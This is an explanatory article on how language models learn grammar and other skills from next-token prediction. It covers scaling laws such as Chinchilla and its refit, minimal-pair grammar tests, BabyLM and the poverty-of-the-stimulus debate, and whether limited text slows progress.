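# How language models learn grammar, mathematics and many languages, and whether limits on training data slow the path to human-level AI

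## What it means for a language model to learn from text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it gets most of its ability from practice at predicting what comes next in text that people have written. That practice takes far more text than any person hears or reads in a lifetime, and the supply of human text is finite. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for this kind of training grows fourfold. Some people conclude that progress must slow towards human-level AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Whether that follows depends on what a model gains from each additional page, which differs for grammar, mathematics and languages with little written text.

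### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, software splits the text into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, in the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", a model might give "to" a probability of 0.25 after "The keys" (the numbers here are invented). After "The keys to the cabinet", it might give "are" a probability of 0.5 and "is" much of the rest, because the singular noun "cabinet" comes immediately before the verb. After "are", it might give "rusty" only 0.01, because many other words could describe the keys.

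The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The errors are 1.39 for "to", 0.69 for "are" and 4.61 for "rusty", an average of 2.23. If the model had given the right token a probability of 1, the error would be zero. Researchers call this measure cross-entropy and count it in nats. The model's loss is its average error over text it has not seen, and lower is better. A loss of 2.23 is equivalent to choosing at random among about nine equally likely tokens, and that number of tokens is called the perplexity. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a starting loss of 10.373 for a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 tokens, which is exactly the loss that results from spreading the probability evenly over the whole vocabulary.

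The model calculates the probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, of which large models have billions. At each training step, an algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would have raised the probability of the tokens that actually came next, and makes that change. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fed their models 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens at a time, so one epoch, or full pass over their 100 million tokens, took about 380 steps. Unique tokens are the distinct text in a training set, counted once however often the model sees it. Multiplying unique tokens by epochs gives the total number of tokens the model processes.

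A language model can learn grammar from predicting text, without being told what a plural is. If it gives "is" a high probability after "The keys to the cabinet", its prediction error rises each time such a sentence continues with "are". Training adjusts the model to reduce this error, and the simplest way to reduce it across all such sentences is to track which noun the verb belongs to. Similarly, learning to multiply improves the model's prediction of the token after "7 × 8 =", and learning to translate improves its prediction of the French half of a web page that carries the same paragraph in English and French. Prediction can therefore teach grammar, arithmetic and translation, provided the text contains enough cases of each.

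### The stages after pretraining, and learning from a prompt

The training described so far is pretraining, the first and longest stage. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not always what a user wants. Given a question, it may well produce five more, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on demonstrations, which are examples of requests with good answers. The task is still next-token prediction and the parameters still change, but the text is a much smaller, hand-picked set.

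In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, the answers are scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that accepts or rejects the result. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs problems and a checker rather than pages of human prose, so a shortage of text does not limit it in the same way as pretraining.

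A model can also pick up a task from its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. Given "walk, walking; jump, jumping; run," for example, the model continues with "running". Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, used in-context learning to test 91 small skills at intervals during pretraining. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, list the mechanisms behind it among the structures that earlier researchers saw form during sudden drops in the loss. A few examples are enough only because the model has already developed the ability to use them over billions of tokens of pretraining, so it would be a mistake to compare a model's three examples with a child's and leave out the pretraining.

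### The Chinchilla scaling law

How much does more text help? The standard answer is a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this curve to the final losses:

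L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published values of the fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It stands for the unpredictability of text itself: after "The keys to the cabinet are", nobody could be sure of "rusty". No amount of data or computing power removes it.
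- A/N^a is the penalty for limited size. Even after perfect training, a model with N parameters falls short of the ideal.
- B/D^b is the penalty for limited data, or more exactly for a limited number of training steps on a finite sample of text.

The group named its largest model Chinchilla, and the formula is known by the same name. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, which gives a predicted loss of about 1.94.

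Halving the data term requires doubling D^b, so D must grow by a factor of 2^(1/b). With b = 0.28, that is 2^3.57, or about 12. Chinchilla would need some 17 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, and its loss would fall by 0.08. Halving the term again would take another factor of 12, to roughly 200 trillion tokens, and would lower the loss by only 0.04 more.

The formula also changed how developers divide their computing power. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, so a fixed budget can go to a bigger model or to more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times the text, and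 it beat Gopher across a large range of tests. The resulting rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of computing power, so four times the computing power calls for twice the text. Many developers now train small models on far more text than this, because small models are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, at 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter.

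The factor of 12 is less certain than the rule of 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart, excluded five outliers and refitted the formula. They got b = 0.3658, with a standard error of 0.02, and E = 1.82. Two faults in the original analysis explained most of the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best solution, as they later confirmed. The early stop made the error bars so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new constants agree with the rule of 20, whereas the old ones implied about 70.

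With b = 0.3658, halving the data term takes about 6.7 times as much data. The table gives the data term for three amounts of text under each set of constants.

| Training tokens | Published, b = 0.28 | Published before rounding, b = 0.2849 | Besiroglu and colleagues, b = 0.3658 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion (as for GPT-3) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 1.4 trillion (as for Chinchilla) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
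| 15 trillion (as for Llama 3 8B) | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Data needed to halve the term | 12 times | 11.4 times | 6.7 times |

(These models learned from different collections of text, so the rows show amounts of data and are not estimates for the models themselves.)

The re-fit is mixed news for anyone short of text. It implies faster returns from additional text, but it also puts more of the loss into E, which data cannot reduce, and so leaves less to gain. For a model like Chinchilla, all three sets of constants give nearly the same total loss, between 1.92 and 1.97, but they differ in how much of it more text could remove.

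Even the corrected exponent is somewhat uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted four published sets of training runs with the usual method, then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the computing power of the largest run, these fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the computing needed to reach the same loss. Better software can reduce that spread, part of which comes from poor optimisation, but cannot remove it. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

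The shape of the formula is also open to question. Because it adds the two penalties, it treats the penalty for scarce data as the same for small and large models. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that size and data interact. The additive formula fit well in the middle of their range but was off by several percent when a model was very large or very small for its data. Adding one constant that links the two terms removed most of this error. Xu and colleagues saw a similar failure when models trained on the same text many times, a case the original law does not cover because it assumes all the text is new. The simple formula is weakest for large models with little new text, which is the situation a data shortage creates. Even with all of these corrections, each further drop in loss still requires multiplying the amount of text, though the multiple is uncertain.

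### What the average hides

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any given skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 0.1 to giving it 0.9. The model has more or less learned to add, but its average loss has dropped by only about 0.002, which is too small to notice on a chart.

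Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a small model to add pairs of three-digit numbers and tracked the loss on each example separately. The overall loss curve was smooth, but it combined sudden gains from groups of examples that improved together at different times. Some groups corresponded to digit positions. They found another group, corresponding to carrying a digit, only after they also split the loss by the direction in which the parameters were moving.

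The same caution applies to comparisons between finished models. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Jurassic-1, which has 178 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of text, using a measure of loss adjusted for the models' different tokens. Chinchilla predicted 14 of them better. One of the two exceptions was mathematics exercises, where Chinchilla's loss was 1.111 and Jurassic-1's was 1.037.

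Language models tend to learn skills in a similar order. Liu and colleagues followed models from four families through up to a trillion tokens of pretraining and recorded when they reached a fixed accuracy on each of 91 skills. Copying came first. Changes of word form, such as "run" to "running", came before translation, and multi-step arithmetic came late. The average rank correlation between models was 0.81, and the order was much the same even where the training text differed. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) cites earlier work in which many abilities appeared once a model's loss fell below a certain threshold, whatever the model's size. So for models that share a training recipe, a lower loss probably means more skills.

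Models trained in different ways can predict text equally well and still differ in other skills. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained one small model on formal logic and another on nested brackets, then trained both on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Both finished with a perplexity of 11.074, but on 17 tests of word forms, reading comprehension and similar skills, the model that started with logic averaged 87.4% and the one that started with brackets averaged 80.3%. The researchers kept only tests on which at least one of their models had reached 80%, so the gap may not hold for harder skills. They also tested both models on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, with only one sentence acceptable. Scores on this test reached about 80% after 10 to 25 billion tokens and then barely changed, while the other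 skills kept improving until the end of training.

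## How models learn grammar, and how much text it takes

Researchers usually test a language model's grammar with minimal pairs, the test on which Cheng and colleagues' scores stopped rising so early. Each pair has one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable one. The tester calculates the probability the model gives each sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The model does not have to state a rule or call anything a mistake, so the test suits a model that has only learned to predict text.

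### What a minimal pair measures

The most widely used collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wrote templates for 67 contrasts in English grammar, and a program filled each template with words to make 1,000 pairs. One set tests agreement, with pairs such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Another tests how English forms questions, pairing the acceptable "Which bikes is John fixing?" with the unacceptable "Which is John fixing bikes?"

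Individual native speakers chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time, and the majority of a group of 20 chose it 96.4% of the time. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, scored 81.5% after training on an estimated 8 billion tokens. It came within about two points of individual people on agreement but was 14 points behind them on "islands", the parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of.

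A model may give a grammatical sentence a low probability because it is long, contains rare words or describes something odd. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite an argument that meaning is the main influence on the probability a model gives to a sentence. Minimal pairs reduce this problem because both sentences have the same length and almost the same words. "Sam ran around some glaciers" describes something odd, but so does the other sentence in its pair. Pairs control for these influences less well when they swap one verb for another, as in "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "Rose wasn't boasting Mark", where "boasting" may be the rarer word. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) adds that the templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in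 structure. A high score therefore covers less of English than 67,000 pairs might suggest.

Passing also doesn't show which rule the model uses. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", "what" is the object of "find", so there is a gap after "find" where the object would normally go. Linguists call this a filler-gap dependency, with "what" as the filler. Warstadt and colleagues found that models mostly passed when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed, but failed when it contained a gap it should not have. A model with the general rule would pass both kinds of test. Following models through training and altering them to see what changes give stronger evidence about what they learn.

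### The order in which grammar appears

Early in training, a language model reduces its loss fastest by learning which tokens are common. Most tokens are something other than "the", but giving "the" a high probability everywhere still produces a much lower loss than treating all tokens as equally likely. The next easy gains come from learning local patterns, such as that a noun or an adjective often follows "the".

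Local word patterns capture only a limited part of grammar. Warstadt and colleagues tested a simple program that predicts each word from the previous four, using counts from 3.1 billion tokens. It scored only 61.2% on BLiMP. When an adjective separated two words that must agree, as in "that nice man", its accuracy fell by 35 points, while the neural networks they tested lost 3 to 5. The neural networks still had trouble with distracting nouns. GPT-2 was 22 points less accurate on subject-verb agreement when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake".

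Some parts of grammar also improve much faster than others as the amount of text grows. Warstadt and colleagues retrained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on samples of up to 64 million tokens. Each doubling of the text raised accuracy by about 6 points on pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", but by less than half a point on islands. They estimated that, if that trend continued, the hardest contrasts would take well over 10^20 tokens to reach human accuracy. Their own results suggest this estimate is far too high. The LSTM was at chance on islands after 83 million tokens, but GPT-2 scored 70.6% after about 8 billion. GPT-2 is a different kind of network, which may explain part of the gap, but a straight line fitted to small samples is still a poor guide to results on larger ones.

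Models also seem to learn grammar for whole classes of words at once. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) followed a small GPT-2 model through 450 checkpoints, copies saved during training, and tracked what it predicted after phrases such as "gave it to the" and "went to the". Verbs like "give" need a recipient, such as "family", while verbs of motion need a place, such as "airport". Differences between these two classes appeared about 50 training steps before any differences within them. For two other classes, the differences between and within them appeared together. If the model learned one verb at a time, its predictions for "give" and "sell" would first drift apart and only later settle into a shared pattern. Individual verbs did drift apart first in Jian and Manning's comparison model, a simple count of which words occur near which verbs.

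A model that learns "give", "sell" and "grant" as a group can apply what it learns from the common verbs to the rare ones, so it probably needs fewer examples of each verb, and therefore less text, to learn grammar.

The same model learned different constructions at different times, and in the same order in three separate training runs:

- Within the first 100 steps, it began to distinguish verbs that take an object from verbs that do not.
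- After step 100, it began to separate verb classes such as giving and motion.
- At roughly steps 1,000 to 2,000, it began to handle relative clauses such as "the person that they sold the land to", where the object of "to" comes much earlier in the sentence.

Relative clauses emerged at different points in training for different verbs. The median starting point was step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "sell". Jian and Manning point out that models may learn common constructions first just because they are common, and their experiment cannot separate the effects of frequency from those of difficulty.

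Models seem to learn verb meanings before they learn grammatical agreement reliably. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on four collections of text, each with 10 million training tokens: speech to children, conversation between adults, Wikipedia, and a mixture of books, periodicals and other writing. They tested verb meaning by replacing the main verb in real sentences, for example changing "sit" to "try" in "You can sit out here by me on the other stool". After one pass over the speech to children, the model chose the right verb almost 80% of the time, but its score on agreement was still below 60%.

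Word order nevertheless helped the models learn what verbs mean. Shuffling the words within each training sentence lowered the verb score for speech to children from 92.9% to about 80%. Replacing the words around the verb with others of the same type, while keeping the order, lowered scores less in all four collections. The comparison is somewhat uneven because replacement changed only 10% to 26% of the words, while shuffling disturbed whole sentences. Scores also fell further as the share of replaced words grew.

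### The attention heads behind grammar

GPT-2 and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes each token using information from other tokens, and components called attention heads set how much each token draws on each of the others. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied how some of these heads come to specialise in grammar, for example by linking a verb to its object. They used BERT, a masked language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token.

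In three training runs from different random starting points, the specialised heads formed abruptly at the start of a steep drop in the loss, between steps 20,000 and 30,000. BLiMP scores rose shortly afterwards. At 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step, the model had by then processed between 2.6 and 3.9 billion tokens, counting repeats. (Chen and colleagues give a figure of about 13 million tokens for 100,000 steps, but their batch size implies 13 billion.)

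This timing alone does not show that the heads cause the improvement, so Chen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever a head linked a word to its grammatical neighbours. After 100,000 steps, the penalised models scored 67% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for normal ones. They were also worse at predicting text overall, with a loss of 2.02 instead of 1.77. But models rewarded for the same links had an even higher loss, 2.39, and still scored 74%. This suggests that the grammar score depends on the links themselves and not just on how well the model predicts text. The penalised models still did much better than chance, so they must have learned some grammar in other ways.

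Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps produced models with a slightly lower loss than normal ones, although the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think that grammatical links compete with another useful strategy, which relies on the words in a passage regardless of how near they are. They suggest that a short delay gives this strategy time to develop. With a longer delay, the specialised heads never formed properly.

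### What more text buys

The clearest measurements of how grammar depends on the amount of text come from *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* by Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020). They compared RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT that was trained on about 30 billion words, with models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They tested the models on BLiMP and trained small classifiers to detect features such as parts of speech from the models' internal activity. They also trained the models further on five tests of language understanding, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage.

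| Words of training text | What the models had learned |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Grammatical features were improving at close to their fastest rate |
| 10 million | About 90% of the possible gain in syntactic features, and nearly all of the gain on agreement |
| 100 million | About 90% of the possible gain on question words and their gaps; BLiMP within 9 points of people |
| 1 billion | Little more grammar; most of the understanding tests improved fastest beyond this point |
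| 30 billion | 6 points more on BLiMP than at 100 million; large gains in commonsense reasoning; most understanding tests still improving |

Zhang and colleagues say models learn agreement early because the words that must agree are usually close together and many sentences contain several examples. Questions and relative clauses are rarer, and the related words in them are often farther apart. The models never learned some contrasts reliably, even from 30 billion words. For example, "Nobody ate more than two cookies" is acceptable but "Nobody ate at least two cookies" is not, a difference that may depend on subtleties of meaning.

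Grammar levels off while other abilities keep improving because a rule of grammar is one pattern that applies to a huge number of sentences. Ten million words make about 500,000 sentences of 20 words, and a large share of them show a verb agreeing with its subject. Knowledge of the world consists of many separate pieces, and practice with one often does little for another. If a particular treaty appears once in every billion words of text, a model trained on 10 million words will probably never come across it. Zhang and colleagues measured commonsense reasoning and language understanding, not factual recall, but the same logic should apply even more strongly to facts.

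Even within grammar, more text does not always help. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021) tested the same models trained on 1 million to 1 billion words. Those trained on more text encoded more information about sentence structure but did not always apply it better in grammar tests. Adding parameters did not help much either. Warstadt and colleagues found almost identical overall BLiMP scores for four versions of GPT-2 with 117 million to 1.56 billion parameters.

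The figure of 10 million to 100 million words counts distinct text, and models usually go over a small collection several times. In Padovani and colleagues' experiment, agreement was still weak after one pass over 10 million tokens of speech to children, and in the written collections agreement caught up with verb meaning only after about three passes. The figure also depends on the kind of model. Zhang and colleagues used masked models, which tend to do better on these tests. Bazin and colleagues compared results from several studies and also found that much of the learning takes place within the first 10 million words. But a GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words scored only 75% on BLiMP, compared with 86% for the best model that combined masked and next-token training.

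Filler-gap dependencies show this slower progress inside a next-token model. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) studied a small GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words of conversation, subtitles and simple articles. They looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that represents an earlier filler, then copied its value from a sentence with a filler, such as "what" in "What did the doctor do?", into a similar sentence without one. If the model uses this information, it should become less likely to predict an object such as "him" next and more likely to predict that the sentence ends.

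On their scale, zero means no effect and anything above 8 is strong. For questions, the effect was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens and 10.6 after 100 million. Across all the conditions they tested, the effect was about 3 after 10 million tokens and became strong after roughly 50 million. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models keep getting better at such dependencies up to about 100 million words.

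Desai and Nair also tested whether the model uses the same mechanism for a much rarer construction, as in "The author, the teacher liked". A direction found in one construction worked in the other, but less well, with effects of 6.2 and 7.8 after 100 million tokens. So the model had learned something general about fillers and gaps, but still treated the two constructions as partly separate. The experiment relied on predictions of full stops and question marks, so punctuation may account for some of the effect.

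### Why distant dependencies need more text

Long dependencies take more text to learn partly because they are rare, and partly because connections between distant words are weaker, so it takes more examples to detect them. Cagnetta and Wyart developed this second idea in 2024 using the random hierarchy model, an artificial language in which every sentence is generated from a tree. A symbol at the top expands into a short string of symbols, each of those expands again, and the bottom row is the text. The rules are random, and each symbol has several possible expansions. Neighbouring tokens often come from the same symbol one level up, so one token gives a lot of information about the next. Distant tokens are connected only through a symbol much higher in the tree, and the choices at every level in between weaken the connection.

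With P examples, chance alone produces apparent correlations of roughly 1/√P. A real correlation of 0.01 therefore stands out only after about 10,000 examples, and a correlation of 0.001 after about a million. If each extra level of the tree made the correlation four times weaker, each level would need 16 times as many examples as the one before. As the amount of text grows, the model can use context from further back, and it learns the levels in stages.

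The same reasoning may explain the data term in the Chinchilla formula, B/D^b. Suppose that correlations in ordinary text shrink with distance d in proportion to 1/d^p. A model can detect them as long as they are larger than about 1/√D, so the longest distance at which it can detect them grows as D^(1/2p). Suppose also that the extra loss from using only the last n tokens shrinks as 1/n^q. Then the extra loss from limited data falls as 1/D^(q/2p), so b equals q/2p. With invented values of 1 for p and 0.6 for q, for example, b would be 0.3, close to the published 0.28. The argument assumes that a model makes full use of every correlation it can detect. Because p and q are properties of the text, it would explain why a better training method alone might not change b.

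Models may learn grammar in less distinct stages when they predict every token. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained small transformers on context-free grammars, which are sets of rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase". They proved that a model's excess loss on such a language is the sum of its excess losses on the parts of the grammar, which they call subgrammars. In their experiments, the models improved on all the subgrammars in parallel, whereas children tend to master simple structures first. Cagnetta and Wyart's models predicted only the last token of each sequence, and their grammars did not allow a phrase to contain another of the same kind. Schulz and colleagues suggest that these differences explain the conflicting results.

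Models can learn things in parallel but at different speeds, so Schulz and colleagues' result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that long dependencies take more text to learn. Even the models that did well overall in Schulz and colleagues' study made mistakes on deeply nested sequences, which the study's grammars rarely produce.

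## Can a model learn grammar from as little speech as a child hears?

Language models learn most of English grammar from 10 million to 100 million words, roughly as many as children hear while learning to talk. In 1965, Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to work out the grammar of their language, so they must have some inborn knowledge of grammar. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. A language model starts without such knowledge, so if it could learn grammar from as many words as a child hears, that would count against Chomsky's argument.

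### The argument and the case of yes/no questions

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the reasoning in five steps, which in plain terms are:

1. A learner has to find the right rule among many possible rules.
2. What the learner hears is limited and noisy, and it also fits many of the wrong rules.
3. Children reliably settle on the right rule anyway.
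4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could do this from the same evidence.
5. Children must therefore have biases specific to language that guide them to the right rule.

The classic example is the yes/no question, which English speakers form by moving the main clause's auxiliary, or helping verb, to the front. "The boy can swim" becomes "Can the boy swim?" A child who hears many questions like this might conclude instead that the first auxiliary in the sentence moves. The two rules give the same result unless another auxiliary comes before the main one, as in "The boy who is smiling can swim". The correct question is then "Can the boy who is smiling swim?", but moving the first auxiliary produces "Is the boy who smiling can swim?"

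A question like "Can the boy who is smiling swim?" would let a child reject the wrong rule, but such questions are rare. In 2002, Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang estimated that they make up less than 0.1% of the sentences spoken to children. Yang and colleagues found 0.22% in their own collection of text, using a filter designed to catch too many sentences rather than too few. Sentences in that collection average about seven words, so even 0.1% would be about 1,400 sentences in 10 million words. The evidence is scarce but probably exists, and the argument depends on how much a learner can learn from it.

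Children do learn the rule. In a 1987 study by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children younger than about four and a half got such questions right 38% of the time, and older children, up to age six, got them right 80% of the time. Adults rarely tell children which questions are ungrammatical, so correction probably doesn't explain the improvement.

### How many words a child hears by age five

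Yang and colleagues compare three estimates of how many words a child has heard by age five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. They use 10 million as a low figure, 30 million as a middle one and 50 million as a high one. The 100 million words often used in experiments are what a child has heard by about age 12.

Some of the spread depends on whether the count includes conversations children overhear and television they watch. In some communities, adults seldom speak directly to young children. Bazin and colleagues cite research on the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people, as an example. Children who hear little still learn to talk, so a model trained on 10 million words is a better test of Chomsky's argument than one trained on 100 million.

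### The BabyLM challenge

In BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best model they can on roughly as many words as a child hears. The limit is 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. Participants may use their own text or a collection the organisers provide. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current 100-million-word collection contains 28.4 million words from CHILDES, a database of conversations with children. The rest is mostly children's stories, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia.

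GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, has the best grammar scores. It combines masked and next-token training. In the comparison by Bazin and colleagues, it scored 81% on the BLiMP minimal pairs after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. The higher score is about 3 points below the average individual's but 10 points below the majority vote of 20 people. Bazin and colleagues think the majority vote may be the more accurate standard, because each person judged only 335 of the 67,000 pairs.

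Small differences between scores deserve some caution. Papusoi and Nisioi (2025) found that a program using only word frequencies scored surprisingly well on the BabyLM evaluation. They traced this to a flaw in the scoring software, which could award full marks to a system that assigned the same probability to both sentences in every pair. Neural networks rarely produce exact ties, so the flaw probably had little effect on the leading scores.

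The early competitions limited the number of words but not the number of times a model could go over them. In 2024, entries that used more computing power tended to do better, and the organisers later introduced a limit of about ten passes. A model in the 10-million-word track may now process 100 million words, counting repeats, and a model in the larger track may process a billion. Choshen and colleagues explain the limit by arguing that children are unlikely to hear the same sentences hundreds of times, and that allowing hundreds of passes gives an advantage to research groups with more computers.

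Imitating other features of childhood has helped less than changing the network or the training method. The language children hear becomes more complex as they grow, but ordering the training text from simple to complex did not consistently improve scores. Choosing the order according to the model's progress made a substantial difference, though Bazin and colleagues note that this may not resemble anything children do.

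The 2026 competition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, with 100 million words across the three languages. The organisers plan to hold their workshop in late October, so the results so far come from participants' papers and the public leaderboard:

- Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, held first place in the multilingual track when they submitted their entry, 11 points above their baseline. They used a larger model that reads single characters, and they had another language model summarise and translate the English training text.
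- One entry in the 100-million-word English track, described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), beat the official GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine tests. It also had the track's highest score on a test of basic world knowledge, but that score was only 59.5%, and guessing would give 50%.
- Early in the competition, on 6 May, the best posted score on the English BLiMP pairs was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The same paper describes a model trained only on French that scored 85.97% on minimal pairs in Quebec French, although the two tests may differ in difficulty.

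These early results show no sign that the 2026 entries have closed the gap with people on English grammar. The low score for world knowledge fits the earlier finding that models need much more text to learn facts than to learn grammar.

### Testing the constructions behind the argument

BLiMP covers a broad range of grammar, much of it common in everyday speech. Chomsky's argument concerns rules for which children hear hardly any deciding examples, so a high BLiMP score does not answer it. Yang and colleagues therefore built PoSH-Bench, a set of 4,500 minimal pairs covering four kinds of construction that linguists often cite in the debate:

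- **Yes/no questions** with more than one auxiliary.
- **Islands**, which BLiMP also tests.
- **Binding**, which determines what words like "herself" can refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", "herself" has to mean the girl.
- **"Wanna"**, which can replace "want to" in some questions but not others. "Who do you want to laugh?" is acceptable, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

They trained transformers, LSTMs and a program that counts sequences of up to five words. The training collections had 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words, and transcribed speech and subtitles made up about three quarters of the three smaller ones. To test whether models need the rare sentences that would directly settle the rules for yes/no questions and binding, the researchers also made versions of the three smaller collections without those sentences.

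The table shows the transformers' scores on some of these tests, next to results from earlier studies of children. The 10-million-word and 50-million-word models learned from the filtered text, and the 100-million-word model learned from unfiltered text.

| Construction | 10M words | 50M words | 100M words | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 56% | 54% | 52% | 38% before about 4½; 80% from then to nearly 6 |
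| Islands such as "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 74% | 91% | 94% | 67% at 3; 78% at 4 |
| Islands such as "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" | 37% | 42% | 65% | 55% at 3 to 4; 93% at 4 to 5 |
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% | 58% at 4 to 4½; 89% at 6 to 6½ |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 92% | No scores by age |

The children produced sentences or acted out their meaning, whereas the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to pairs of sentences. The percentages are not directly comparable, but the trends are informative. Children's accuracy on binding rose by more than 30 points in about two years, while the transformers gained about 20 points as their input grew from 10 million to 100 million words. Children also improved quickly on yes/no questions, but the transformers stayed close to chance at every size. On islands like "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", the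 models did at least as well as young children.

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformers scored above chance in all four categories after only 10 million words, even without the deciding examples. They take this as evidence that the models learned something about sentence structure. That conclusion is weaker for two of the categories, because the word-counting program did at least about as well after training on the same 10 million words. It scored 61% on yes/no questions, better than the transformers, and 77% on "wanna", about the same. The program uses only which words tend to appear close together, so it cannot be using the structure of the whole sentence. The evidence from islands is stronger, because the transformers averaged 68% there and the word-counting program 58%.

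Even the results for islands depend on the test. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues that used stricter tests and found that models trained on 10 million to 100 million words had not learned two of the three types of island in PoSH-Bench.

Removing the deciding examples made no consistent difference. At 50 million words, transformers scored 65% on binding without them and 62% with them, so the models must have learned whatever they learned about binding from other sentences. This supports the view that indirect evidence can replace some of the examples children rarely hear. It provides little evidence about yes/no questions, because the models barely learned those either way.

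Training on much more text does help with yes/no questions. The original GPT-2 scored 79% on them after training on 40 gigabytes of text, over a hundred times what a five-year-old has heard. This kind of network can learn to prefer the correct questions, but it seems to need far more evidence than a child does.

### Would built-in biases help?

If children learn faster because they have helpful biases, giving a model similar biases might close the gap. Yang and colleagues tried three with small transformers trained on 10 million words:

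- They trained a model on nested brackets before it saw any English, to encourage it to look for structures inside other structures.
- They steered a model's attention to follow the grammatical links between words, which a separate parsing program supplied.
- They made a model focus on nearby words at first and gradually relaxed this limit, to imitate the growth of a child's working memory.

The model with grammatical links did best on BLiMP and two other broad grammar tests, followed by the model with the memory limit. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were smaller and less consistent, and no single bias helped with everything. The grammatical links helped with yes/no questions and binding but not with islands, whereas combining the brackets with the memory limit did help with islands.

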